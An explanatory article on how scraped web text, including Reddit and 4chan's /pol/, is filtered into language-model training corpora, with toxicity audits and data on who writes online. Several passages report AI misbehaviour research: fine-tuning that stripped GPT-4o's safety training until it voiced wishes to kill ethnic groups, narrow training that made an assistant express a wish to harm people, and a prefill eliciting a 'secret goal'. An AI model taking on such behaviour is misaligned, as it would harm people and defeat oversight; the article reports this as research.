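# What language models learn from scraped internet text, including 4chan and Reddit

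## How does scraped text become a language model, and what is the worry?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers shape those probabilities in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment across a very large body of text, called the corpus, most of which usually comes from the public web. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way.

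The web contains encyclopedias, newspapers and scientific papers. It also contains propaganda, a great deal of fiction, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for racism and abuse, and Reddit, a network of user-run forums that range from careful to vicious. What a model learns from this text, and whether post-training removes any of it, depends on how the model is built. The process is easiest to understand by following a single post.

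### From a forum post to a training step

Suppose someone on a home-networking forum writes, "Mods here are useless, just reboot the router." The comment contains sound advice and a small insult.

Scraped text usually enters a corpus through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages and gives the archive away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June, including 479 million addresses it had not crawled before. The raw page files take up 82.68 tebibytes compressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), while the plain text extracted from them takes up 5.69 tebibytes, because most of a web page, by volume, is code and layout.

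Many developers don't publish the next steps. The Allen Institute for AI does for its open model Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts at each stage. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024. A program strips the code from each page and keeps the text. Even this step changes the corpus a good deal. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a naive extractor yielded about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a tool that also discards menus and boilerplate yielded 45 billion.

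Next, a blocklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites. Simple rules remove documents that are too short or too long, consist largely of symbols, repeat themselves or contain stock spam phrases, and a classifier removes documents that are not in English. This leaves 38.8 billion documents. The router post gets through if its thread is long enough and its site is not on the blocklist. None of the filters that Ettinger and colleagues list at this stage checks whether the people in a thread are being cruel to one another. Some developers do add such a check. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, includes a classifier for sensitive content.

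The next step is to remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. A second pass removed near-copies, such as the same thread mirrored on another domain with a different header, and kept the most recently crawled version. A final pass cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, many of them page headers and footers. This left 9.7 billion documents.

A post that survives these steps may still be left out. One classifier sorts the documents into 24 topics, and another scores each document's quality by how closely it resembles chosen examples, including chatbot conversations and explanatory answers from a Reddit forum. The team discards low-scoring text and repeats the highest-scoring text up to seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion appear in the final training mix. The mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them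 from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs, code and mathematics.

Roughly one in eighty crawled documents reaches the model. Most of the discarded documents are probably foreign-language pages and duplicates, since only about 40% of crawled documents pass the English filter in a similar pipeline described in *FineWeb2* (2025). Still, the corpus is a developer's selection from the web, with some pages counted several times, so the model is never trained on the web in its natural proportions.

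A tokenizer cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. In a training step, the model receives a batch of token sequences and, at every position, produces a probability for each token that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that followed and slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make that token a little more probable. The same calculation applies to insults and advice, so it makes "useless" more probable after "Mods here are" and "router" more probable after "just reboot the".

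### What the loss rewards

Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicted, and that number is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The loss is a sum over every token in the text, and training reduces it. If the model gave "useless" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.6.

Suppose 30% of the people who write a certain opening go on to insult someone and 70% go on to say thanks. A model that gives the insult a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93. The second model predicts the text less well, so training will move it back towards 0.3, where the average loss is lowest.

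If p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's, the average loss is the cross-entropy, H(p,q). *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard identity H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p‖q). H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so in general the loss is lowest when the model matches what people wrote. The formula has no term for truth or kindness, which affect the result only so far as they affected the writing or the developer's choice of what to include.

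Any large corpus contains errors and half-truths, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained model would produce some falsehoods even if its corpus contained none. The clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

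The bar in p(token | preceding tokens) means "given". The model learns how people continue a particular opening, so it predicts different text after a thread on a hostile board than after the first lines of a nursing textbook. It can assign abuse a high probability in one setting and almost none in the other, and both predictions can be accurate.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped. In practice, the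 line between pretraining and post-training has blurred. Olmo 3 goes through a midtraining stage of 100 billion more selected tokens, between its main pretraining run and a final stage that extends it to long documents, and this midtraining data already includes example instructions and answers. Another 5.9% of that stage consists of question-and-answer pairs that a model generated from Reddit material, so text from a forum can enter the same model both in its original form and as generated questions and answers.

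Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step of post-training. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and train the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same form of loss as in pretraining. Lambert describes this stage as mostly teaching format, such as the habit of responding to a question with an answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLHF also gives the model examples of what to avoid. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so training that pushes too hard towards a high score starts to produce answers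 that score well without being what people want.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's reasoning model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where much of the checking can be automated.

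Post-training takes much less time than the base training before it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues put base training at about 47 days and post-training at about 9.

### Four things "the model's values" can mean

People who argue about what a model has picked up from the web often have different things in mind.

They may mean how often the model produces abuse or conspiracy theories when nobody asked for them. A researcher can sample thousands of continuations of ordinary openings and count how many contain either. The resulting rate depends heavily on which openings the researcher chooses.

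They may mean the opinion the model gives when asked, for example in reply to a survey question about immigration. The question itself raises the subject, and the format of the answer is usually fixed in advance.

A third meaning concerns behavior. Post-training gives a model a default persona, the Assistant, and we can observe what this character does when given a task, a tool or a chance to cheat. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the character from the network that generates it, much as we distinguish Hamlet from Shakespeare. They say it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's goals and values, but attributing goals to the network is far more doubtful.

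Finally, the model represents concepts internally as patterns in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Researchers can find some of these patterns and switch them on. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work that found patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. Each pattern was active on text in which people behaved that way, and when the researchers injected one into the network, the Assistant began to behave that way too.

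What a model represents, what it says and how it acts are different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model needs some representation of cruelty to recognise a cruel message and decline to write it, so finding that representation doesn't show whether the model is cruel or kind. A model may answer a survey tactfully and still cut corners when it has a deadline and access to a file system. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example of a runaway machine's goal in discussions of AI takeover. The answer that followed was harmless. The experiment is good evidence that the model associates scheming AI with paperclips, but almost no evidence that the Assistant wants to make them.

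### The worry, and two replies

In the strongest version of the worry, the corpus includes the worst parts of the web, and the training loss makes the model match what people wrote there as closely as it matches anything else. Nearly all of the training happens at this stage, which gives the model its knowledge, its habits of reasoning and its picture of people. Developers teach it acceptable behavior only afterwards, in a much shorter phase. On this view, that phase changes what the model shows but not what it has become, so a clever prompt or a little further training will bring the hidden behavior back out.

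In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that a model absorbs whichever values are implicit in the raw data, and that aligning it afterwards amounts to "putting lipstick on a pig". They point to how easily users break safety training, and they want developers to rewrite the corpus itself so that the model learns values from the first token. The paper calls for reform and reports no experiment of its own.

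Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the firm AE Studio made the same case to a wider public in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025. They wrote that twenty minutes and $10 of credits on OpenAI's developer platform had been enough to expose what lay beneath GPT-4o's safety training. MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) quotes them as saying that the model then fantasised, unprompted, about America's downfall and about killing ethnic groups. Results like these have led some researchers to call such models shoggoths, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. But Berg and Rosenblatt had fine-tuned the model first. The extra training may have uncovered something that was already there, or it may have made something new out of ordinary knowledge. If twenty minutes of training can change a model this much, the brevity of post-training doesn't prove that its effects are shallow, which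 weakens one argument for the worry.

The simplest reply to this worry is that most of the corpus is nothing like 4chan. Developers block some sites, discard low-scoring pages and add papers and code in bulk, and overtly hateful text makes up a small share of what is left. Audits can check these proportions, but they don't settle the matter alone, because a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. A tenth of one percent of Olmo 3's mix would be nearly six billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion it takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

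The other reply is that a model can know about cruelty without endorsing it. A novelist can write a convincing murderer, and a model that predicts forum threads well has to be able to write the bully, the victim and the moderator who steps in. Marks and colleagues think post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model can write. They accept that the model can still write the bully and that the Assistant can be a different character, but they are less sure how complete this account is. They also describe experiments in which developers trained a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, and the Assistant came to express a wish to harm people, as though the training had changed its character. If such narrow training can do that, the other characters still matter, even for a model that endorses none of them.

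## What do web-scale training corpora contain?

Outsiders can read a training corpus only when its developer publishes it, so most of what researchers know about language models' training text comes from a few open collections. Researchers have to guess how closely commercial corpora resemble these collections.

### Five open corpora

Google researchers built C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from one month of Common Crawl in 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped very short pages, and discarded any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. The obscenity rule also removes harmless writing by and about minorities. The nonprofit EleutherAI built The Pile in 2020 by combining web pages with 21 other sources, including medical papers, court opinions, books, code and internal emails from the energy company Enron.

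The AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024, and a group of universities and companies released DCLM-Baseline the same year. Both corpora contain only web pages. Dolma 3 is the latest corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, which used it to train Olmo 3.

| Corpus | Approximate size in tokens | Sources | Main method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | 156 billion | One month of Common Crawl | Rules about form, plus a word blocklist |
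| The Pile (2020) | 383 billion | Common Crawl and 21 other collections | Choice of sources by hand |
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Rules about form and repetition |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | 4 trillion | Common Crawl | Top 10% by a quality classifier |
| Dolma 3 Mix (2025) | 5.9 trillion | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematics and other | Topic and quality scores |

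Corpus sizes are only roughly comparable because developers count tokens with different tokenizers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses one tokenizer for both The Pile and Dolma 1.7, a predecessor of the Allen Institute's Dolma 3, and reports 383 billion tokens for the first and 2.6 trillion for the second. Ettinger and colleagues chose the data for Dolma 3 from a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens.

Filtering has also shifted from removing pages that look bad, as C4's rules do, to selecting pages that look good. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes DCLM-Baseline as the best-scoring tenth of a web corpus that had already gone through rule-based filtering and deduplication. The scoring classifier learned what good text looks like from instructions and answers for training chatbots and from answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A thread full of insults probably scores badly, but only because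 it doesn't read like an explanation, so a calm, well-organised case for a conspiracy theory might score quite well.

Ettinger and colleagues used test results to set the balance of topics in Dolma 3. They trained many tiny, 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text. They measured how well each model predicted the answers to benchmark questions, then fitted equations to estimate how well any other mixture would score. The mixture with the best estimated score gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web. A topic's share of this corpus therefore depends largely on how much it helps with benchmarks, and is a poor measure of how common the topic is online.

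### What commercial developers disclose

Commercial developers publish much less, although two laws now require them to publish some information. California's AB 2013 covers companies that offer generative AI to people in the state. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the law requires only high-level information, such as the general sources of the data and its approximate size. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures that list broad categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners and data from users. Neither identifies a specific dataset, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over the law.

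The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content in the format set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers that scrape the web must list the top 10% of domains by size, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

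Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers the summaries its researchers could find, some only by accident. No provider named the sites it had crawled. The group has since found more summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* scores 80 of them and describes problems with vague and incomplete information. The audits below therefore cover open corpora. Commercial developers start from much of the same web, but may filter it more or less heavily.

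### How much of it is toxic?

In the most detailed recent count, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and used GPT-4o to classify them. Their prompt covers five kinds of harm and sorts pages by intent. A page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with a harm, "topical" if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and "toxic" if it promotes it. For example, an encyclopedia article on the history of American riots is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

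By this definition, 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl were toxic, compared with 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages in each category. A page can fall under several harms, so the percentages in a column can add up to more than its total.

| Harm | Common Crawl: toxic | Common Crawl: topical | C4: toxic | C4: topical | FineWeb: toxic | FineWeb: topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
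| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Any harm | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

Sexual content, most of it explicit pornography, accounts for just over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl. It is much rarer in the two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, so filters seem to remove it fairly well. They don't seem to do much about hate, since the share of hateful pages is slightly higher in both corpora than in the raw crawl. The share of pages that discuss hate or violence is two to three times as high as in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to quality rules that remove a lot of shopping pages, which leaves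 proportionally more news, health and law. In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by more than ten to one.

FineWeb's total is close to Common Crawl's mainly because of self-inflicted harm, a category that consists mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The classifier also produces the most false positives in this category. Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand to test the prompt. They agreed with 59% of its flags for self-inflicted harm and 87% of its flags for toxicity of any kind. The prompt flagged 79% of the pages they considered toxic.

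Hate was harder to detect. The prompt found only 61% of the hateful pages, and 73% of those it flagged were in fact hateful. Mendu and colleagues blame news reports, which repeat hateful statements without endorsing them. These two error rates push the estimate in opposite directions, and a simple correction combines them:

true share ≈ flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the fraction of flagged pages that are hateful, and recall is the fraction of hateful pages that the prompt flags. Multiplying the share of pages flagged by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the share that are hateful. For Common Crawl, this is 0.2% × 0.73 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.24%, and for FineWeb it is about 0.36%. If every flagged page were hateful, the estimates would rise to 0.33% and 0.49%. The correction is rough because 43 of the 491 test pages were hateful, a far higher proportion than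 on the web, and precision usually falls when hateful pages are rarer. But correcting for low recall alone would not raise the estimates from a few pages in a thousand to a few in a hundred.

Estimates of hate speech in web text can vary with the definition used. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 audit by Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the Microsoft team's figure. Luccioni and Viviano relied on keywords, which also pick up pages that quote or condemn a slur. For sexually explicit material, where there is less disagreement over definitions, they found about 2%, almost the same as the later audit.

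To avoid relying on samples, Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search index over the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, as filtered for a Swiss language model. The index covers about 1.5 terabytes of text. They also began to index a version of FineWeb selected for educational value. A researcher can search for a slur or a false claim and see every matching passage with its web address, usually in a fraction of a second.

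Search results from the index show why word counts are a poor measure of toxicity. A search for the German phrase "Halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your face", returned a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling mugs. A search of the educational corpus for "vaccines cause autism" returned a parenting site explaining that they don't, a blog that answered the question only with "No", a page claiming that Japanese data prove they do, and a news agency story republished by the conspiracy site Infowars. The index makes such pages easy to find, but someone still has to read them to judge whether they are toxic, and the paper doesn't report what share of the text is toxic overall.

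Propaganda may influence a model even when it makes up a small share of the corpus. Altemir Marinas and colleagues point to Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles in 2024. Even if a single Common Crawl snapshot of 2.1 billion pages had included all of them, they would make up less than 0.2% of it. But on a subject that few other people write about, the network could supply a large part of the text a model learns from.

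Mendu and colleagues also tested how readily models continue this kind of material. They took 10,376 passages from their audited pages, cut each one at a point chosen to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation, and gave the openings to six base models. The models turned about 10% of the safe openings into toxic passages. That is well above the toxic share of any of the three corpora, as expected for passages picked for their risk. When the opening was already toxic, the full passage was toxic 76% of the time, but this figure is a poor measure of how the models continue text because the classifier judged the opening and the continuation together.

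### Reddit

Reddit users have influenced training data through their votes as well as their posts. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. This was an easy way to filter for quality, and it yielded about 8 million documents. Users voted for their own reasons, so a link could earn three points by being useful, funny or infuriating. EleutherAI used a similar method for one part of The Pile.

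The Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five now plays a comparable role. The quality classifiers for DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 learned from its answers, so one community's taste affects which pages from the rest of the web are included in those datasets. Reddit also contains toxic material, and Mendu and colleagues use a thread whose title crudely insults conservatives as an example of toxic ideological content.

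Developers can also use the posts themselves, which volunteers have collected in bulk archives. The amount varies widely between training mixes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) trained its research models on a custom mix drawn largely from earlier Allen Institute corpora, and Reddit supplied 11.9% of the tokens, more than books or Wikipedia. The seven sources that *OLMo-Detect* lists for OLMo 2's main pretraining mix don't include a separate Reddit collection. Dolma 3's main mix doesn't have one either, so Reddit pages can enter it only through the general crawl.

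Reddit licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in 2024, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic over alleged scraping, a case that AI Accountability Lab mentions in its review of training summaries. A licence permits a developer to use the posts, but we can't tell from it how many the developer kept after filtering or which forums they came from.

### 4chan

4chan has about 70 boards, many of them devoted to hobbies such as video games and Japanese animation. Its reputation for racism comes largely from one of them, /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect". *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a public dataset of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from more than 3.3 million threads, covering June 2016 to November 2019.

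The researchers had to copy 4chan threads before the site deleted them. Each board has room for a limited number of active threads. When someone starts a new one, the thread that has gone longest without a reply moves to an archive, and 4chan deletes it within seven days. The researchers' program checked the board every five minutes and copied each thread as it went inactive. It missed about 6% of threads, apparently because volunteer moderators had already removed them for breaking the rules.

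About half of the posts came from the United States. The board averaged 112,000 posts a day and reached 390,000 on the day of the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump was the person users named most often, in 1.8% of posts, and Jews and Israel were among the ten most common names of any kind. When the researchers grouped words that tend to occur together, slurs against Jews appeared in the leading topics of every year, along with elections, arguments about race and country, and a great deal of swearing.

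Papasavva and colleagues measured the posts' toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that rates from 0 to 1 how rude or disrespectful a comment is. Of the posts that contained text, 37% scored above 0.5. On a stricter version of the score, which makes more allowance for friendly swearing, 27% did.

These figures are very high, but most posts on /pol/ still did not register as rude. Some of those posts are no doubt ordinary conversation. Others may be hateful in ways that the tool misses, since /pol/ users have their own coded slang and antisemitic insinuation can be polite. When Mendu and colleagues tried Perspective on their hand-labelled web pages, it found only 51% of the toxic ones. The 37% is best read as a measure of rudeness, and the share of posts that promote hatred could be higher or lower.

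The amount of 4chan text in a general web corpus is hard to estimate. Common Crawl takes a snapshot roughly once a month, and most threads are deleted sooner than that, so its crawler has only a small chance of catching any given one. But 4chan text can also enter a corpus through sites that archive deleted threads, and through news stories and posts on other forums that quote it. A developer could also add it deliberately by downloading the /pol/ dataset, as researchers have done for experimental training runs.

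Even the whole dataset would be small compared with a modern corpus. If the average post were 30 tokens long, 134.5 million posts would total about 4 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the Dolma 3 mix.

Outsiders can't tell whether current commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini were trained on 4chan pages, how many pages survived filtering, or whether those pages came from /pol/ or a cooking board. OpenAI and Anthropic name no datasets in their California disclosures, and the European summaries don't name the sites that developers crawled. Even full compliance with the European template might not show whether 4chan was included. Developers need to list only the largest tenth of the domains they crawled, and 4chan may well not be among them because it deletes its pages within days.

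### Text written by AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The study covers 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots going back to 2019. The share was close to zero before ChatGPT, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

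Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues adjusted their estimate of how much web text is AI-generated. They used snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text, to measure how often each detector flags human writing as AI, and labelled test collections to measure how much AI text it misses. They corrected for both kinds of error separately for different languages and types of site.

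The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. That is the share of pages that one detector flagged, with no correction for the AI text it missed. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Pew's use of only English pages doesn't explain its lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. The Visokay figure is the better estimate for the crawl as a whole, because it accounts for detector error and draws on a far larger sample.

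Both numbers describe all the pages online, including old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* notes that only 10–15% of pages have a machine-readable publication date, and that these aren't a random selection. Pew compares its result with research on Internet Archive data, which also found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. About a third is therefore probably the best single estimate for new pages. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, has a higher estimate for a narrower category: AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

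AI text is more common on some kinds of sites than others. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked, which included small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages in 2026, but on only about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages.

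How much AI-written text a corpus contains depends on its date and its filters. C4 and The Pile are older than ChatGPT and contain almost none. If the AI share of the web rose by 8.1 points a year to reach 24%, it was roughly 11% at the end of 2024, when Dolma 3's crawls stop, and most of Dolma 3's snapshots are older still. Filters could raise or lower the share. Deduplication and spam rules probably remove a good deal of mass-produced AI text, but Dolma 3's quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations and may well score chatbot-written pages higher.

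## Whose writing is it, and whose is filtered out?

People still write most of the web, but those who do are a small and unusual part of the population. A corpus can contain thousands of comments from someone who posts every day and nothing from someone who only reads. Developers then filter this text, which removes more of some people's writing than others'.

### A few people write most of it

*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) counted the comments in Reddit's forums for each month of 2021. In an average month, about 10 million accounts commented across some 200,000 forums. The most active 20% of these accounts wrote 84% of the comments, while about half wrote only one comment. The figures exclude people who read without commenting, so the heavy writers are an even smaller share of Reddit's audience.

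Large forums depend more on their heaviest users than small ones do. Machado and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of comments C that a forum with U commenters produces in a month:

C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

The formula gives about 214 comments for 100 commenters, or two each, and about 840,000 comments for 100,000 commenters, or eight each. A core of very active users accounts for much of the increase. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality and is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and close to 1 when one person writes nearly everything. It rises with the size of the forum and levels off only in the largest forums.

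Some of these heavy writers are abusive, but most of their comments are not toxic. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, ran English comments from January 2020 to June 2021 through Google's Perspective tool. They called an account abusive if any of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, and then counted any comment from those accounts as toxic if it scored above 0.8. By this definition, 3.1% of accounts were abusive. These accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments, but their toxic comments made up only 0.8% of all comments.

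In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 members, 30 members write 600 comments each over 18 months, and the other 970 write 37 each. The 30 are 3% of the membership but write 18,000 of the 53,890 comments, or a third. If one in forty of their comments is toxic, that makes 450 toxic comments, or 0.8% of the forum's total. After deleting all 450, a developer still has 17,550 comments from the same 30 people, which is still about a third of the text.

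Someone who writes more has more chances to lose their temper, so we shouldn't think of the 3% as a separate kind of person. If every comment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, a member who wrote 600 comments would have a 45% chance of writing at least one toxic comment, and a member who wrote 37 would have about a 4% chance. Kumar and colleagues found that occasional offenders, who had each posted only a few toxic comments, made up 71% of the abusive accounts and wrote 71% of the toxic comments.

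On Reddit, at least, dedicated abusers wrote only a minority of the abuse, which complicates a popular account of online hostility. beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content* presents a 2024 review by Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel, who compare social media to a funhouse mirror that makes norms look more extreme than they are offline. The comparison is a fair description of how a few people write much of what appears online.

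Readers seem to overestimate how many people post toxic comments. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that about 43% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. Kumar and colleagues had found that 3.1% had. The participants had read how the earlier study defined toxicity, and when shown sample comments, most could tell which ones the classifier had flagged.

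The size of their error depends on the score at which an account counts as toxic. Lee and colleagues recounted the Reddit accounts with lower thresholds, and the share that had crossed the threshold at least once rose to 13.9% at a score of 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. People's guesses were too high at every threshold, by 8 percentage points at the loosest and 38 at the strictest. Although people in the first survey overestimated the number of toxic accounts, they guessed that those accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content, which is close to the actual share of a third. A language model gets even less information about how many people produced the text, because its training loss counts tokens regardless of who wrote them.

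### Who the writers are

Reddit's users are better educated than the American public. Gottfried and Park (2025) report in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* that 26% of American adults said they used the site in the first half of 2025, up from 18% in 2021. About four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Men, Democrats and adults under 30 were also more likely to use it than women, Republicans and older people.

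These figures cover anyone who ever visits, but the people who write differ from visitors as a whole. Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes an experiment in which researchers put 520 Americans into six private Reddit forums and asked them to discuss 20 political topics over four weeks. The most active participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. When the researchers offered some people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, more of them joined in, but the most active members still dominated, so lack of motivation only partly explains the imbalance.

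Americans are heavily over-represented on Reddit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but it had 44% of Reddit's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 (51.6 million of 116 million), according to The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025). Reddit said in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it offers machine translation in 30 languages and that this drives much of its growth abroad. A Reddit page in German may therefore be a translation of an American's comment.

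The same imbalance appears across the wider web. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4. Just over half were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American machine. That could explain part of the gap between Nigeria and the United States, but probably not all of it, since the ratio is more than 3,000 to one.

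Developers often add books, encyclopedias and news to balance the rougher parts of the web, but a narrow group of people writes these too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on who they are. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a small number of them write most of the articles. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often on English Wikipedia are American presidents. In 2018, members of racial minorities held 17% of jobs in American newsrooms but made up 37% of the population. The paper also examines OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's WebText. One percent of its web domains supplied 75% of its documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

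### Quarrels and ordinary days

People also choose what to write about, and few record an uneventful trip to the shops. Computational linguists call this reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme argued in 2013 that how often people write about an action is a poor guide to how often it happens, which is a problem for any program that learns about the world from text.

The evidence that conflict in particular draws people to write is less direct. Kumar and colleagues found that the toxic share of Reddit comments jumped after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, on the day of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and when users campaigned against a bot meant to encourage kinder language. In the Max Planck experiment, people who found a discussion toxic or polarised tended to stay silent, but among those who did comment, people with this impression tended to comment more.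 This is a correlation, and people who argue a lot may simply notice more arguments.

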